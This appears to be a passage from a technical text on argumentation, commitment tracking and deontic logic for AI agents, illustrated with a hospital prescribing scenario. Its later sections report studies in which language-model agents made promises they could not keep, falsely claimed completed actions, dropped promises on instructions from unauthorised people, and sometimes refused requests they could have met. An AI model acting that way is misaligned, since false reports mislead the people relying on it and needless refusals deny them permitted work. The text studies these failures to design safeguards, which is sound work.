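The tie arises because the discredited allergy entry still counts against one drug and in favour of the other. It also comes from treating an argument that supports a belief as one that supports a decision, a distinction that *A unified setting for inference and decision* (2012) maintains. A3 supports a belief about the patient and is not evidence that amoxicillin cures pneumonia, so it shouldn't be listed among amoxicillin's merits.

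A careful PROforma developer would avoid the tie by changing the condition of both allergy arguments to "penicillin allergy on record and no later negative test". After the test, both arguments disappear, and amoxicillin wins 1 to 0. But the developer has to foresee every fact that could discredit an argument and write it into every condition that needs it. That is easy with two drugs, but with a hospital's full drug list, somebody will eventually update one condition and forget another.

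Fox and colleagues allow for a more general repair. If one reason favours option A, another favours option B, and a third casts doubt on the reason for A, they would prefer B, other things being equal. The doubt removes the reason for A instead of adding another reason for B.

### Attacks and the grounded extension

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a framework built entirely on this relation. It consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which others. The framework ignores what the arguments are about. It defines which of them a reasoner can accept together, using a few notions that *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments* states compactly:

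- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another.
- A set S defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

To compute the grounded extension of a finite framework, a program starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly until the set stops changing. The first application gives exactly the arguments that have no attackers, because those are the only ones the empty set defends.

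In the hospital case, A2 attacks A1. Before the test there are no other attacks:

```
F(∅)         =  {A2, D1}     nothing attacks A2 or D1
F({A2, D1})  =  {A2, D1}     no change, so stop
```

The agent accepts the argument for doxycycline and rejects the one for amoxicillin, just as it did by counting. The negative test adds A3, which attacks both A2 and D1:

```
F(∅)         =  {A3}         only A3 has no attacker
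F({A3})      =  {A1, A3}     A3 attacks A2, so it defends A1
F({A1, A3})  =  {A1, A3}     no change, so stop
```

The grounded extension is A1 and A3. A1 is accepted again because the only argument against it has been defeated. The agent therefore gives amoxicillin, without any of the edits that the PROforma program needed.

This is safer than a tie in one respect. When two drugs tie, a program may still have to choose one, and it may do so based on the order in which a developer listed them, which no clinician would have reviewed.

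In another respect the attack method is more dangerous, because it gives a single argument more power. If the laboratory filed another patient's result under this patient's name, A3 is false, and the false argument moves the agent all the way from doxycycline to a penicillin. With the plain count, the same error produces only a tie, which might prompt somebody to look. The developer can add a further argument, A4: nobody has confirmed that the test result belongs to this patient. A4 attacks A3 and stands until a nurse or a program confirms the match. With A4 in place, the computation gives:

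```
F(∅)              =  {A4}
F({A4})           =  {A2, A4, D1}
F({A2, A4, D1})   =  {A2, A4, D1}
```

The agent goes back to doxycycline. This places the burden of proof on the evidence that would permit the more dangerous drug. Placing it there is a clinical policy, so a clinician needs to approve it.

### When arguments attack each other

A hospital might consider the record and the test equally credible. A2 and D1, which both rely on the record, would then attack A3 in return. Every argument would have an attacker, so F(∅) would be empty, and so would the grounded extension. The agent would accept none of the arguments and would have to ask a person.

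Other definitions of acceptance, called semantics, yield larger sets of arguments here. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. In this example, the preferred and stable extensions are the same two sets, {A1, A3}, in which the test is right and amoxicillin is appropriate, and {A2, D1}, in which the record is right and doxycycline is appropriate. *Computational Argumentation*, a university course reader (Prakken, 2025), treats the approaches that assign each argument a unique status separately from those that allow several assignments.

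When there are several extensions, an agent can be sceptical and accept only the arguments in all of them, or credulous and accept any argument in at least one. A credulous prescribing agent could justify either drug. It would be sensible to release drugs under the sceptical policy and raise warnings under the credulous one, because a danger that appears in even one reasonable view of the case deserves attention.

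The choice also affects how long the computation can take:

| Question about an argument | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | Polynomial time |
| Is it in at least one preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in at least one stable extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every stable extension? | coNP-complete |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete, thought to be harder still |

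Polynomial time means that the work grows moderately with the number of arguments. For the other entries, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Four arguments have 16 subsets, and 40 have about a trillion. With 40 arguments, the grounded computation needs at most 40 rounds that add anything, because each such round adds at least one argument. Good solvers handle many large frameworks quickly under the harder semantics, but an agent with a deadline has to plan for the slow ones.

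Under stable semantics, there may be no stable extension if three arguments attack one another in a circle. A program that checks whether an argument belongs to every stable extension then returns "yes" for every argument, because there is no extension to provide a counterexample. The developer must check that a stable extension exists before the agent acts on the answer.

### Defeasible Logic Programming

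Dung's framework takes the arguments and attacks as given. García and Simari, in *Defeasible Logic Programming An Argumentative Approach*, describe a language, DeLP, that constructs both from rules. A DeLP program contains facts, strict rules that have no exceptions, and defeasible rules. Written with `-<` for a defeasible rule and `~` for "not", the hospital case after the test is:

```
pneumonia.    allergy_on_record.    negative_test.

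give(amoxicillin)   -<  pneumonia.
~give(amoxicillin)  -<  pneumonia, allergic.
give(doxycycline)   -<  pneumonia, allergic.
allergic            -<  allergy_on_record.
~allergic           -<  allergy_on_record, negative_test.
```

An argument in DeLP is a minimal set of defeasible rules that, together with the facts and strict rules, yields a conclusion without producing a contradiction. A2 consists of two rules, one from the record to the allergy and one from the allergy to withholding amoxicillin. A3 contradicts A2 at the intermediate step, `allergic`. D1 depends on the same step, so A3 also attacks D1. The developer doesn't have to list either attack.

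The interpreter decides whether an attack succeeds by comparing the attacker with the part of the argument it attacks. By default, the more specific argument wins, meaning the one that uses more information or reaches its conclusion more directly. A3 uses the record and the test, whereas the argument that the patient is allergic uses only the record, so A3 wins. García and Simari call a winning attacker a proper defeater. If neither argument is better, they call the attacker a blocking defeater. Developers can replace specificity with an explicit ranking of the rules.

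When somebody queries `give(amoxicillin)`, the interpreter builds a tree with A1 at the root, the defeaters of A1 below it, their own defeaters below them, and so on. It marks the ends of the branches as undefeated and works upwards. An argument is defeated if at least one argument directly below it is undefeated:

```
A1   undefeated
└─ A2   defeated
   └─ A3   undefeated
```

The answer is YES. DeLP has three other answers: NO if the opposite conclusion stands, UNDECIDED if neither stands, and UNKNOWN if the program contains no such term. Distinguishing the last two is useful because a query with a misspelt drug name returns UNKNOWN rather than a misleading NO. The interpreter also saves time by skipping branches that can no longer affect the result. Once it finds one undefeated attacker, it stops looking for more.

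DeLP is designed so that a conclusion cannot win just by having more arguments on its side. In one of García and Simari's examples, Hobbes is a tiger, which suggests that he is dangerous, but he is also a baby and a pet, and each of these suggests that he is not. None of the three arguments is better than another. If the pet argument could block the tiger argument after the tiger argument had blocked the baby argument, the conclusion that Hobbes is not dangerous would win merely because two arguments support it and one opposes it. DeLP prevents this by allowing only a proper defeater to be used against a blocking defeater.

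The same restriction can produce a dangerous result in the hospital. Suppose that the developer shortens the last rule of the program:

```
~allergic  -<  negative_test.
```

With this rule, A3 no longer uses the record, so it is no longer more specific than the argument for the allergy, and the two block each other. The program now answers UNDECIDED when asked whether the patient is allergic, but YES when asked whether to give amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. It answers YES because A2 defeats A1, A3 blocks A2, and the only possible reply to A3 is another blocking defeater, which DeLP forbids.

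This follows from the design and is not a fault in the interpreter. García and Simari give an example with the same structure, in which a program cannot decide whether Nixon is a pacifist but still concludes that he has a gun because he lives in Chicago. They regard it as an advantage that indecision on one question does not spread to others. When the question is whether a drug could kill the patient, it should spread. The developer can make it do so by changing the first rule:

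```
give(amoxicillin)  -<  pneumonia, ~allergic.
```

Prescribing amoxicillin now requires a surviving argument that the patient is not allergic. As with Jason's stronger negation, a patient with no allergy record needs an explicit entry stating that they are not allergic.

The choice between strict and defeasible rules matters just as much. No argument can attack a conclusion that follows from facts and strict rules alone. If the developer wrote the rule from `allergy_on_record` to `allergic` as strict, a negative test would have no effect, however reliable. Strict rules suit things that are true by definition, such as that amoxicillin is a penicillin. A rule that starts from a record entry should be defeasible, because the entry may be a clerical error.

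### ASPIC+

ASPIC+, which Henry Prakken published in 2010, also builds arguments from strict and defeasible rules but then applies Dung's semantics to them. It distinguishes three ways to attack an argument. In the hospital case, they would be:

- Undermining attacks a premise: the allergy entry belongs to another patient.
- Rebutting attacks the conclusion of a defeasible rule: the patient is not allergic, because the test was negative.
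- Undercutting attacks the step from premise to conclusion: this entry came from a questionnaire that often mistakes side effects for allergies, so it is a poor reason to infer an allergy.

An undermining or rebutting attack fails if the argument under attack is stronger, according to a ranking that the developer supplies. An undercutting attack normally succeeds whatever the ranking. A reliable record can outrank the negative test if the developer writes the test as a rebuttal, but the ranking has no effect if the developer writes it as an undercutter. Reviewers should therefore ask for a reason whenever an undercutter removes a safety objection.

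The ranking of test and record determines the result in both systems. The table assumes that the allergy argument A2 outranks A1 throughout, that A3 is a rebuttal, and that ASPIC+ uses the grounded extension:

| Ranking | Plain count | ASPIC+ | DeLP, original rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test above record | Tie | Amoxicillin | Amoxicillin |
| Test and record equal | Tie | Neither drug | Amoxicillin |
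| Record above test | Tie | Doxycycline | Doxycycline |

A buyer told only that a product "uses formal argumentation" cannot predict how it will handle the case in the middle row, so the supplier should run that case in front of the buyer. The same applies when developers use these systems for arguments about which norm prevails.

### Arguments in Jason agents

Jason's belief base can hold logical rules as well as facts. Alison Panisson, Rafael Bordini and colleagues used this in 2014 to add defeasible reasoning to Jason agents: the developer writes defeasible rules as beliefs, and further rules in the belief base work out which conclusions stand. Plans can then test the result. With `stands` as an illustrative name for that test, the prescribing agent needs one plan for acting and one for indecision:

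```
+!treat(P) : stands(give(P, D))      <-  give(P, D).
+!treat(P) : not stands(give(P, _))  <-  call_doctor(P).
```

The two earlier AgentSpeak plans checked the allergy directly in their contexts. Now the medical reasoning is in separate rules that a pharmacist can read together. If no plan called a doctor in undecided cases, the agent would have no applicable plan and the patient would go untreated.

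Arguments may also come from several agents that know different things. *Multi-Agent Systems based on Contextual Defeasible Logic considering Focus* (Monte-Alto, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla, 2020) presents a model for BDI agents in which each agent ranks the others by how much it trusts them. In the paper's scenario, Alice finds an unfamiliar mushroom and sends its description to four other agents. Bob concludes that it is not edible because there is a sack at the base of its stem, and Dennis concludes the same after learning that it is an amanita. Catherine believes that springtime amanitas are edible, and Eric identifies the mushroom as one. Alice trusts Catherine more than Bob or Dennis, so she concludes that she can eat the mushroom.

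Counting would have given the opposite result, two to one. The trust order may well be right, since Catherine's answer rests on a detailed identification by Eric, whom Alice trusts most. But the order does not account for how harmful each mistake would be. If Alice wrongly rejects the mushroom, she misses a meal, but eating a poisonous one could kill her. A prescribing agent that ranks its sources only by trust would have the same weakness when a trusted source reports no allergy and a less trusted one reports a severe reaction.

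### Arguments from language models

All these systems need somebody to write the rules. Language models can produce arguments without them. Gabriel Freedman and colleagues, in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2025), use a model to judge whether a claim is true:

1. The model writes an argument for the claim and an argument against it. It can go a level deeper and do the same for each of these arguments.
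2. The model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1.
3. A fixed formula computes the final strength of every argument and then of the claim, starting from the deepest level.
4. The system accepts the claim if its strength is above 0.5.

The formula, called DF-QuAD, lies somewhere between weighing and attacking. For an argument or claim with base score v, supporters of strength s₁, s₂ and so on, and attackers of strength a₁, a₂ and so on:

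```
s  =  1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…
a  =  1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

strength  =  v + (1 − v)(s − a)    if s ≥ a
strength  =  v − v(a − s)          if a > s
```

In this example, the claim "amoxicillin is suitable" has a base score of 0.5, and A1, A2 and A3 have invented scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Before the test, a exceeds s by 0.1, so the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the system rejects it. After the test, A3 reduces A2 from 0.9 to 0.045, and the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.755, or about 0.88.

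A person who disagrees can change a score or add an argument and see exactly how the result changes, which a free-text explanation from a language model does not guarantee. Freedman and colleagues tested the method on claims derived from the question sets TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and MedQA (medical examinations). It was roughly as accurate as ordinary step-by-step prompting, so the reason to use it is that people can inspect and contest the result.

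MArgE, a 2025 system, combines arguments from several language models into one structure. It checked claims better than single models and the original method did. Also in 2025, Kevin Zhou and colleagues compared ways of obtaining the scores and found that prompting the model directly for a number worked better than much more complex techniques. With that method, the most important numbers in the computation are the model's own estimates. All these experiments used claims with known answers, and none measured harm to patients.

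Repetition can also distort the formula's result. Three supporting arguments with a strength of 0.5 each combine to 0.875, even if they are the same argument in different words. A hospital that used such a system would need to remove duplicate arguments before applying the formula.

### False and missing arguments

Every method here only works out what follows from the arguments it is given, so if those arguments are wrong, the results may be wrong too.

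Missing information can be harder to notice than false information. *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (Schulz and Toni, 2014) describes a fictional eye doctor, Dr Smith, who intends to offer laser surgery to a short-sighted student called Peter. His decision-support program recommends implanted lenses instead. Under one of its rules, a student is short of money unless his parents are rich. The program has no information about Peter's parents, so it assumes that they are not rich and rules out the surgery. Schulz and Toni translate such programs into arguments whose assumptions other arguments can attack, and present the result as a tree. The formal evaluation doesn't correct the mistake, but Dr Smith could use the tree to find the assumption and ask Peter about it.

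The evaluation can also show which arguments most need checking. A program can remove each argument in turn and compute the grounded extension again. After the negative test, this gives:

| Argument removed | Grounded extension | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A3 | None |
| A2 | A1, A3 | Amoxicillin |
| D1 | A1, A3 | Amoxicillin |
| A3 | A2, D1 | Doxycycline |

Only removing A3 replaces one drug with another, so a pharmacist who has time to verify only one item before the release should verify the allergy test.

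No such procedure can test an argument that nobody has thought of, but developers can make omissions less likely by writing general patterns of argument. In the aspirin simulation, the safety agent applies the pattern that if a treatment worsens a condition the patient has, this is an argument against the treatment. A program can apply this pattern to every candidate drug and every condition on record, so nobody has to write a separate argument about aspirin and gastritis.

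It also helps to consult people who disagree. Haggith (1996), in *A meta-level argumentation framework for representing and reasoning about disagreement*, criticises the usual practice of settling experts' disagreements before anything enters the knowledge base, because the program then contains only the consensus. Her system, FORA, keeps the conflicting views and represents the relations between them separately from the language used to write each expert's knowledge. She compares its user to the chair of a meeting, who hears the experts argue and remains responsible for the decision. An agent that acts alone at 13:50 has no such user, but the hospital can hear the experts' disagreements while it is writing the rules. If an allergy was never recorded, the agent still depends on somebody asking the patient.

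## Writing commitments and tracking whether they are kept

The hospital forbids the release of an unconfirmed dose, so choosing doxycycline is not enough to get it to the patient. The prescribing agent depends for confirmation on the pharmacy agent, which it can't inspect or control. It has only the pharmacy agent's promise, made at 10:20, to confirm within 30 minutes. To use that promise, the prescribing agent needs a way to record it, work out later whether it still stands, and notice a breach.

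### Three meanings of "commitment"

In Fox's domino model, commitment happens inside a single agent, when it stops weighing candidates and settles on one. The candidate may be a belief, such as a diagnosis, or a plan, such as a course of doxycycline.

A commitment strategy is a rule about when an agent gives up a goal or plan. An agent that drops its goals at every distraction is unlikely to finish what it starts. In the theory Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque present in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), an agent therefore keeps a "persistent goal" until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. GOAL's default strategy is stricter, because the agent keeps even goals that have become impossible. If the agent misses the deadline for the goal "treatment started by 14:00", it keeps that goal forever under GOAL's default, while an agent of Cohen and Levesque's kind drops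 it as impossible. Under either strategy, the agent also needs the goal of starting treatment late if it is to help the patient.

A social commitment is a debtor's promise to a creditor. It differs from the other two mainly in who may end it. The prescribing agent can revise its choice of drug or give up a plan on its own, but the pharmacy agent can't release itself from its promise merely by changing its mind. The rest of this section uses "commitment" in this sense.

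### AGENT-0's commitment rule

Shoham's AGENT-0, often described as the first agent programming language, already had promises between agents. The developer writes commitment rules, each with a condition on incoming messages, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of promises to make when both hold. In an example by Mascardi and colleagues, a seller of oranges receives an order, commits to the buyer to ship them, and commits to itself to update its stock. A rule for the pharmacy agent might be:

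```
(COMMIT
  (?agent REQUEST (DO ?time (confirm_dose ?patient ?drug)))
  (B (now (pharmacist_on_duty)))
  (?agent (DO ?time (confirm_dose ?patient ?drug))))
```

If another agent requests a confirmation and the pharmacy agent believes that a pharmacist is on duty, the pharmacy agent commits to that agent to confirm the dose. In each cycle, the interpreter reads new messages and updates the agent's beliefs and commitments, then carries out the commitments that are due. `?time` is the moment for performing the action, so the language cannot directly express "at any time before 10:50".

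AGENT-0 treats commitment and obligation as nearly the same because Shoham's underlying logic has one operator, `OBL`, for both. In that logic, a decision is an obligation to oneself. This works as long as every duty comes from one of the agent's own commitment rules, but the 14:00 deadline does not, because nobody promised to meet it.

### Social commitments and their life cycle

In AGENT-0, a commitment is part of the debtor's mental state. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) instead treats it as a relation between agents, with a name so that other commitments can refer to it. The relation has four parts: the debtor, the creditor, the state of affairs the debtor is to bring about, and a "context group" (the hospital in the example), whose norms apply and which settles disputes.

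Later work usually leaves the group implicit and adds a condition:

```
C(debtor, creditor, condition, promise)
```

Once the condition holds, the debtor owes what it promised. Singh lists six operations on commitments: create, discharge, cancel, release, delegate and assign. A commitment with conditions and deadlines can also become detached or violated, as in the life cycle that *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) uses.

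| Event | Effect | Who brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment comes into force | Usually the debtor, by sending a message |
| Detach | The condition now holds, so the debtor owes the promise outright | Whoever makes the condition true |
| Discharge | The promise comes true | Usually the debtor |
| Violate | The deadline passes and the promise is still not true | Nobody has to act |
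| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, if the group's policies allow it |
| Release | The debtor no longer owes anything, and has neither succeeded nor failed | The creditor or the group |
| Delegate | Another agent becomes the debtor | The new debtor or the group |
| Assign | Another agent becomes the creditor | The creditor, if authorised, or the group |

Cancelling and releasing are easy to confuse in code because both end a commitment early. If the pharmacy agent cancels, it has broken its commitment to the prescribing agent, and the hospital may want to know why. Nothing has gone wrong if the prescribing agent releases it because a doctor has changed the drug. A program that records both as "closed" loses this difference. Singh holds that the clauses for revoking a commitment matter as much as the conditions for satisfying it. A hospital could, for example, allow the pharmacy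 agent to cancel only if it notifies the prescribing agent at once.

In Singh's scheme, a debtor cannot transfer its promise to another agent just by announcing the transfer. The new debtor has to accept the promise, or the group has to impose it. The creditor still needs to find out who now owes the confirmation. Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, represent each obligation as a token that one participant holds and can hand to another, with each transfer recorded. They apply this to communities of people and language-model agents, in which every action must be traceable to the party ultimately responsible.

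### Rules for creation, discharge and violation

The event calculus is a logic for working out what is true at a given time from a list of events. Its basic objects are events, time points and fluents (statements whose truth can change over time). Once an event initiates a fluent, the fluent holds until another event terminates it. *Semantic Web Technology for Agent Communication Protocols* (Berges, Bermúdez and colleagues, 2008) treats messages as events and commitments as fluents. In this scheme, a request creates a conditional commitment, under which the receiver will owe what the sender asked for if the receiver accepts.

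The following rules adapt theirs and add a deadline. X is the debtor, Y the creditor, P the promise, E any event and T the time. `true` in the condition slot means that no condition remains to be met.

```
creation
   Initiates(request(Y, X, P), C(X, Y, accepted(X, P), P), T)

detachment
   Initiates(E, C(X, Y, true, P), T)  and  Terminates(E, C(X, Y, Q, P), T)
      if  HoldsAt(C(X, Y, Q, P), T)  and  Initiates(E, Q, T)

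discharge
   Initiates(E, discharged(X, Y, P), T)  and  Terminates(E, C(X, Y, true, P), T)
      if  HoldsAt(C(X, Y, true, P), T)  and  Initiates(E, P, T)

violation
   Initiates(passed(D), violated(X, Y, P), T)  and  Terminates(passed(D), C(X, Y, true, P), T)
      if  HoldsAt(C(X, Y, true, P), T)  and  due(P, D)
```

The clock produces the event `passed(D)` just after the deadline D, so a confirmation at exactly 10:50 is still on time. The violation rule needs this event because a breach is something not happening, which produces no message. A program that runs its rules only when a message arrives will not detect the breach until the next message.

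As printed, the detachment rule from Berges and colleagues requires the creditor to make the condition true. But in their example, where one agent asks another for the time, the condition is the debtor's acceptance, so a literal implementation would leave that commitment conditional forever. Their discharge rule requires the debtor itself to fulfil the promise, whereas the version above accepts a confirmation from anyone. A hospital may prefer their stricter rule, so that a message from an unknown program can't count as the pharmacy's confirmation.

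### What messages can prove

An auditor with the message log, a clock and these rules can work out the state of the pharmacy agent's promise at any moment, without the source code of either agent. The prescribing agent can do the same by running the rules on its own copy of the messages. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI*, distinguish between a logic that an agent uses for its own reasoning and one that a designer uses to check the agent from outside. Commitment rules can serve both purposes.

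A claim about intention, such as "The pharmacy agent intended to confirm the dose", is about the inside of a program, which may come from another supplier and may have no component that corresponds to an intention. Even with full access to the program, an auditor would first need a theory of which internal states count as intending. If the agent sent its promise and then did nothing, the log shows that it broke the promise, but not whether it planned to act and crashed or never planned to act.

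Messages alone can show that a promise was kept only if the promise is about a message. Singh contrasts a promise to make the sky green with a promise to make it appear green to the creditor. Similarly, a pharmacy agent might promise to send a confirmation or to make sure that the dose is right. The log can show that the agent sent the confirmation, but somebody has to examine the dose to check that it is right.

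### The promise from 10:20 to 11:05

Suppose that the confirmation arrives at 11:05, fifteen minutes late. The rules give the following trace:

| Time | Event | State of the commitment | What the prescribing agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | It requests a confirmation | Created, conditional on acceptance | The pharmacy agent owes nothing yet |
| 10:20 | The pharmacy agent promises to confirm within 30 minutes | Detached, due at 10:50 | It may plan on a confirmation by 10:50, but must not treat the dose as confirmed |
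| 10:50 | The deadline passes without a message | Violated | It can no longer rely on the promise, and the ban on release still applies |
| 11:05 | The confirmation arrives | Still violated | The dose is confirmed, so the ban no longer blocks its release |

At 10:50 the prescribing agent has 3 hours and 10 minutes left before treatment must start. It can ask again, find another pharmacist or call a doctor. Without a record of the promise, it would know that the dose was unconfirmed but not that the confirmation was late, and it might still be waiting at 13:50.

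The 11:05 message confirms the dose, which is all that the rule about release requires, but the promise to confirm by 10:50 remains broken. Without the violation rule, the message would discharge the commitment, and a manager counting broken promises at the end of the month would find none. If a developer wants to give the debtor more time, the clean way to do so with Singh's operations is for the creditor to release the old commitment and the debtor to make a new one, so that the record shows both deadlines.

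The prescribing agent should be careful about blaming the pharmacy agent, because at 10:50 it knows only that it has not received a confirmation. The pharmacy agent may have sent one at 10:45 that was delayed, in which case the two agents now disagree about whether the promise was kept.

### Connecting promises to goals

The commitment life cycle doesn't make the pharmacy agent act, so the agent can correctly record that it owes a confirmation and never start work on it. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Pankaj Telang, Munindar Singh and Neil Yorke-Smith, 2019) addresses this by giving goals their own life cycle, with the states active, suspended, achieved, failed and abandoned. It adds practical rules that link changes in one life cycle to changes in the other.

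In the hospital, the rules would work roughly as follows. The prescribing agent has the goal of getting the dose confirmed and can't achieve it alone, so it seeks a commitment from the pharmacy agent. When that commitment becomes detached, the pharmacy agent adopts the goal of confirming the dose. If a doctor stops the treatment, the prescribing agent abandons its goal and releases the pharmacy agent, which then drops its own goal. If the pharmacy agent breaks its commitment, the prescribing agent keeps its goal active and looks for another way to achieve it.

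The convergence results guarantee that if agents follow such rules, their goals and commitments will eventually match. This rules out a common type of coordination fault in which, for instance, the pharmacy agent keeps working on a confirmation that nobody wants. The results don't guarantee that the agents will match by 14:00, or that the dose will be confirmed, since two agents that have both given up also match. And because goals are private, the prescribing agent can't verify that the pharmacy agent follows the rules.

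### Keeping both agents' records in agreement

Each agent infers the state of a commitment from the messages that it has sent or received, so two agents can apply identical rules and reach different answers. Tosca is a method for working out which extra messages they need. It takes two inputs: the messages that the agents already exchange, and a specification of the commitment in a language called Cupid. In a layout close to Cupid's, the pharmacy's promise would be:

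```
commitment ConfirmDose  pharmacy to prescriber
  create     request
  detach     accept
  discharge  confirm [, accept + 30]
```

The last line means that the confirmation must come within 30 minutes of the acceptance.

Tosca's standard for agreement, called alignment, is less demanding than requiring identical records. If the creditor infers that a commitment has been created, detached or violated, the debtor must be able to infer it too, because otherwise the creditor expects something the debtor doesn't know about. If the debtor infers that it has discharged the commitment, or that the commitment expired because its condition didn't come true in time, the creditor must be able to infer that too. It does no harm if the debtor believes for a while that it owes more than the creditor expects.

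The method breaks each of these requirements down into single messages and checks whether the agent that needs to know about each message sends or receives it. If not, Tosca adds a message that forwards it to that agent. In King and colleagues' example, a customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money for a merchant. The payment obliges the merchant to ship the goods, but the merchant never sees it, so Tosca adds a message from the customer to the merchant. The same problem would arise in the hospital if the pharmacy agent sent its confirmations only to the patient record system. The pharmacy agent would conclude that it had kept its promise, while the prescribing agent would conclude at 10:50 that the promise had been violated. Tosca would add a message that copies the confirmation to the prescribing agent.

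King and colleagues prove two theorems about the extended protocol. First, if the original protocol could always run to completion and never produced contradictory information, the same is true of the extended one. Second, whatever has happened so far, some continuation brings the agents into alignment. That continuation depends on the agents sending the forwarding messages, which Tosca does not require them to do.

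The theorems also assume that delays and differences between clocks don't affect what the agents infer. King and colleagues recommend time limits ten times as long as the largest delay or clock difference. By that standard, a 30-minute promise is safe if messages arrive within about three minutes and the clocks differ by no more than that. Using the same rules for a ten-second promise would be unwise on a hospital network that sometimes stalls for five seconds.

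### Promises between language-model agents

Recent systems apply these ideas to agents built on language models, which make promises in ordinary sentences unless a developer gives them a stricter format. In *GenCoord* (2026), each agent proposes a sequence of tasks for itself and what it wants its partner to do next. A program creates a commitment only if the two proposals are compatible and contain no circular dependencies, and later checks the commitment against what the agents did. If one agent promises to deliver planks and the other promises to build something from them, the second is obliged to build only once the first has delivered the planks.

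An agent may also need help to keep a commitment, as the pharmacy agent would if it used a separate service to calculate doses. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a graph to link a commitment to those that support it. When a commitment ends, the agents close or release the ones that existed only to support it. The protocol defines message types for negotiating a delegation, reporting progress, verifying the outcome and updating a commitment's state.

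Language models turn out to be poor at judging who may release a promise. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise*, tested six models in a simulated company chat. An assistant promises a team member to do something once a condition holds, and later somebody cancels the request. Only the person who received the promise, or someone whom that person or the company's policy authorises, has the right to do so. Models made two opposite mistakes:

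- Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, carried out the promised action in 69 per cent of runs after the creditor had directly cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation and then lost track of it.
- The larger Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 89 and 83 per cent of runs when a colleague with no authority told them to, if they had no policy to go by.

When Wei and colleagues showed the models a correct record of who was owed the promise, fewer models obeyed the wrong person. But three models became more likely to act on a cancelled promise, apparently because the record still listed it as open. Adding the promise's current status to the record reduced that error. They then let five of the models keep the record themselves. Without a policy on releases, the models recorded unauthorised cancellations as valid in 42 to 85 per cent of the relevant runs. GPT-6 Luna handled 83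 per cent of cases fully correctly with both the record and a one-paragraph policy, compared with 49 per cent with the policy alone.

All of this took place in scripted English-language office chats, and the promises were made to people. Still, a hospital can avoid much of the problem by having ordinary code, rather than the model, decide whether to accept a release. The code accepts one only from the creditor or someone the hospital has authorised. If a nurse remarks that the dose check is no longer needed, the code keeps the commitment open and queries the prescribing agent.

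### Promises that the debtor cannot keep

A sceptic may object that recording promises doesn't make them any more reliable. The pharmacy agent's promise looks the same in the log whether a pharmacist is at the desk or the pharmacy is closed. Shoham's theory deals with this by assuming good faith, meaning that agents commit only to what they believe they can do. Nothing in the commitment itself enforces this assumption.

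For language-model agents the assumption is often false. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. They sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and the like to four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 37.2 per cent of the replies contained an empty promise, and another 8.7 per cent claimed that the model had already done something it had not. These figures come from an automated checker that flags too many replies, but the combined rate for both failures is still at least 31.5 per cent if we count only those that human reviewers would probably confirm. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent of cases, but it also judged the replies.

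The objection is correct, so a buyer should treat the ability to keep a promise as a separate requirement. The buyer can test much of this ability before the system goes live, because it depends on the agent's configuration. A pharmacy agent that promises a confirmation within 30 minutes must be able to run again after it has replied, to look up doses or reach somebody who can, and to send a message unprompted. Without all three abilities, it cannot keep a promise made at 10:20 to confirm by 10:50.

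An agent that has the right tool may still not use it. In Tang and colleagues' tests, models with a scheduler made 7.6 per cent of the relevant promises without scheduling anything. Telling the models what they could and couldn't do after replying nearly halved the failures when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Stricter instructions helped more, but also led the models to refuse requests they could have met. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones caused fewer such refusals, but it makes the agent withdraw the promise and doesn't get the task scheduled.

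A hospital could go further by having the prescribing agent reject any promise that arrives without the number of a queued task. The task may still have the wrong time or patient, which the tests by Tang and colleagues didn't check either. A pharmacist who was on duty at 10:20 may also be called to an emergency at 10:30. So the prescribing agent still needs a plan for 10:50, and the recorded deadline triggers it.

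## Writing obligations, permissions and exceptions

Promises do not cover the 14:00 deadline or the ban on unconfirmed doses, so the prescribing agent needs another notation for these duties. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has provided such notations since the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded the modern field in 1951. Its best-known system works well for rules that everybody obeys but fails on rules about what to do after somebody has broken another rule, which are common in hospitals.

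### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds an operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. `Oa` means that a is obligatory, where a is a statement such as "treatment has started". Permission and prohibition are abbreviations:

```
Pa  =  ¬O¬a     a is permitted:  not-a is not obligatory
Fa  =  O¬a      a is forbidden:  not-a is obligatory
```

McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, list the principles that govern O:

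```
K    O(a → b) → (Oa → Ob)
D    Oa → Pa
RN   if a is a theorem, then so is Oa
```

Axiom K lets duties combine. If treatment must start, and it must be that treatment starts only if the dose is confirmed, then the dose must be confirmed. Axiom D implies that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* call it the "No Conflicts" axiom. These principles also yield the rule RM, under which whatever follows logically from something obligatory is itself obligatory.

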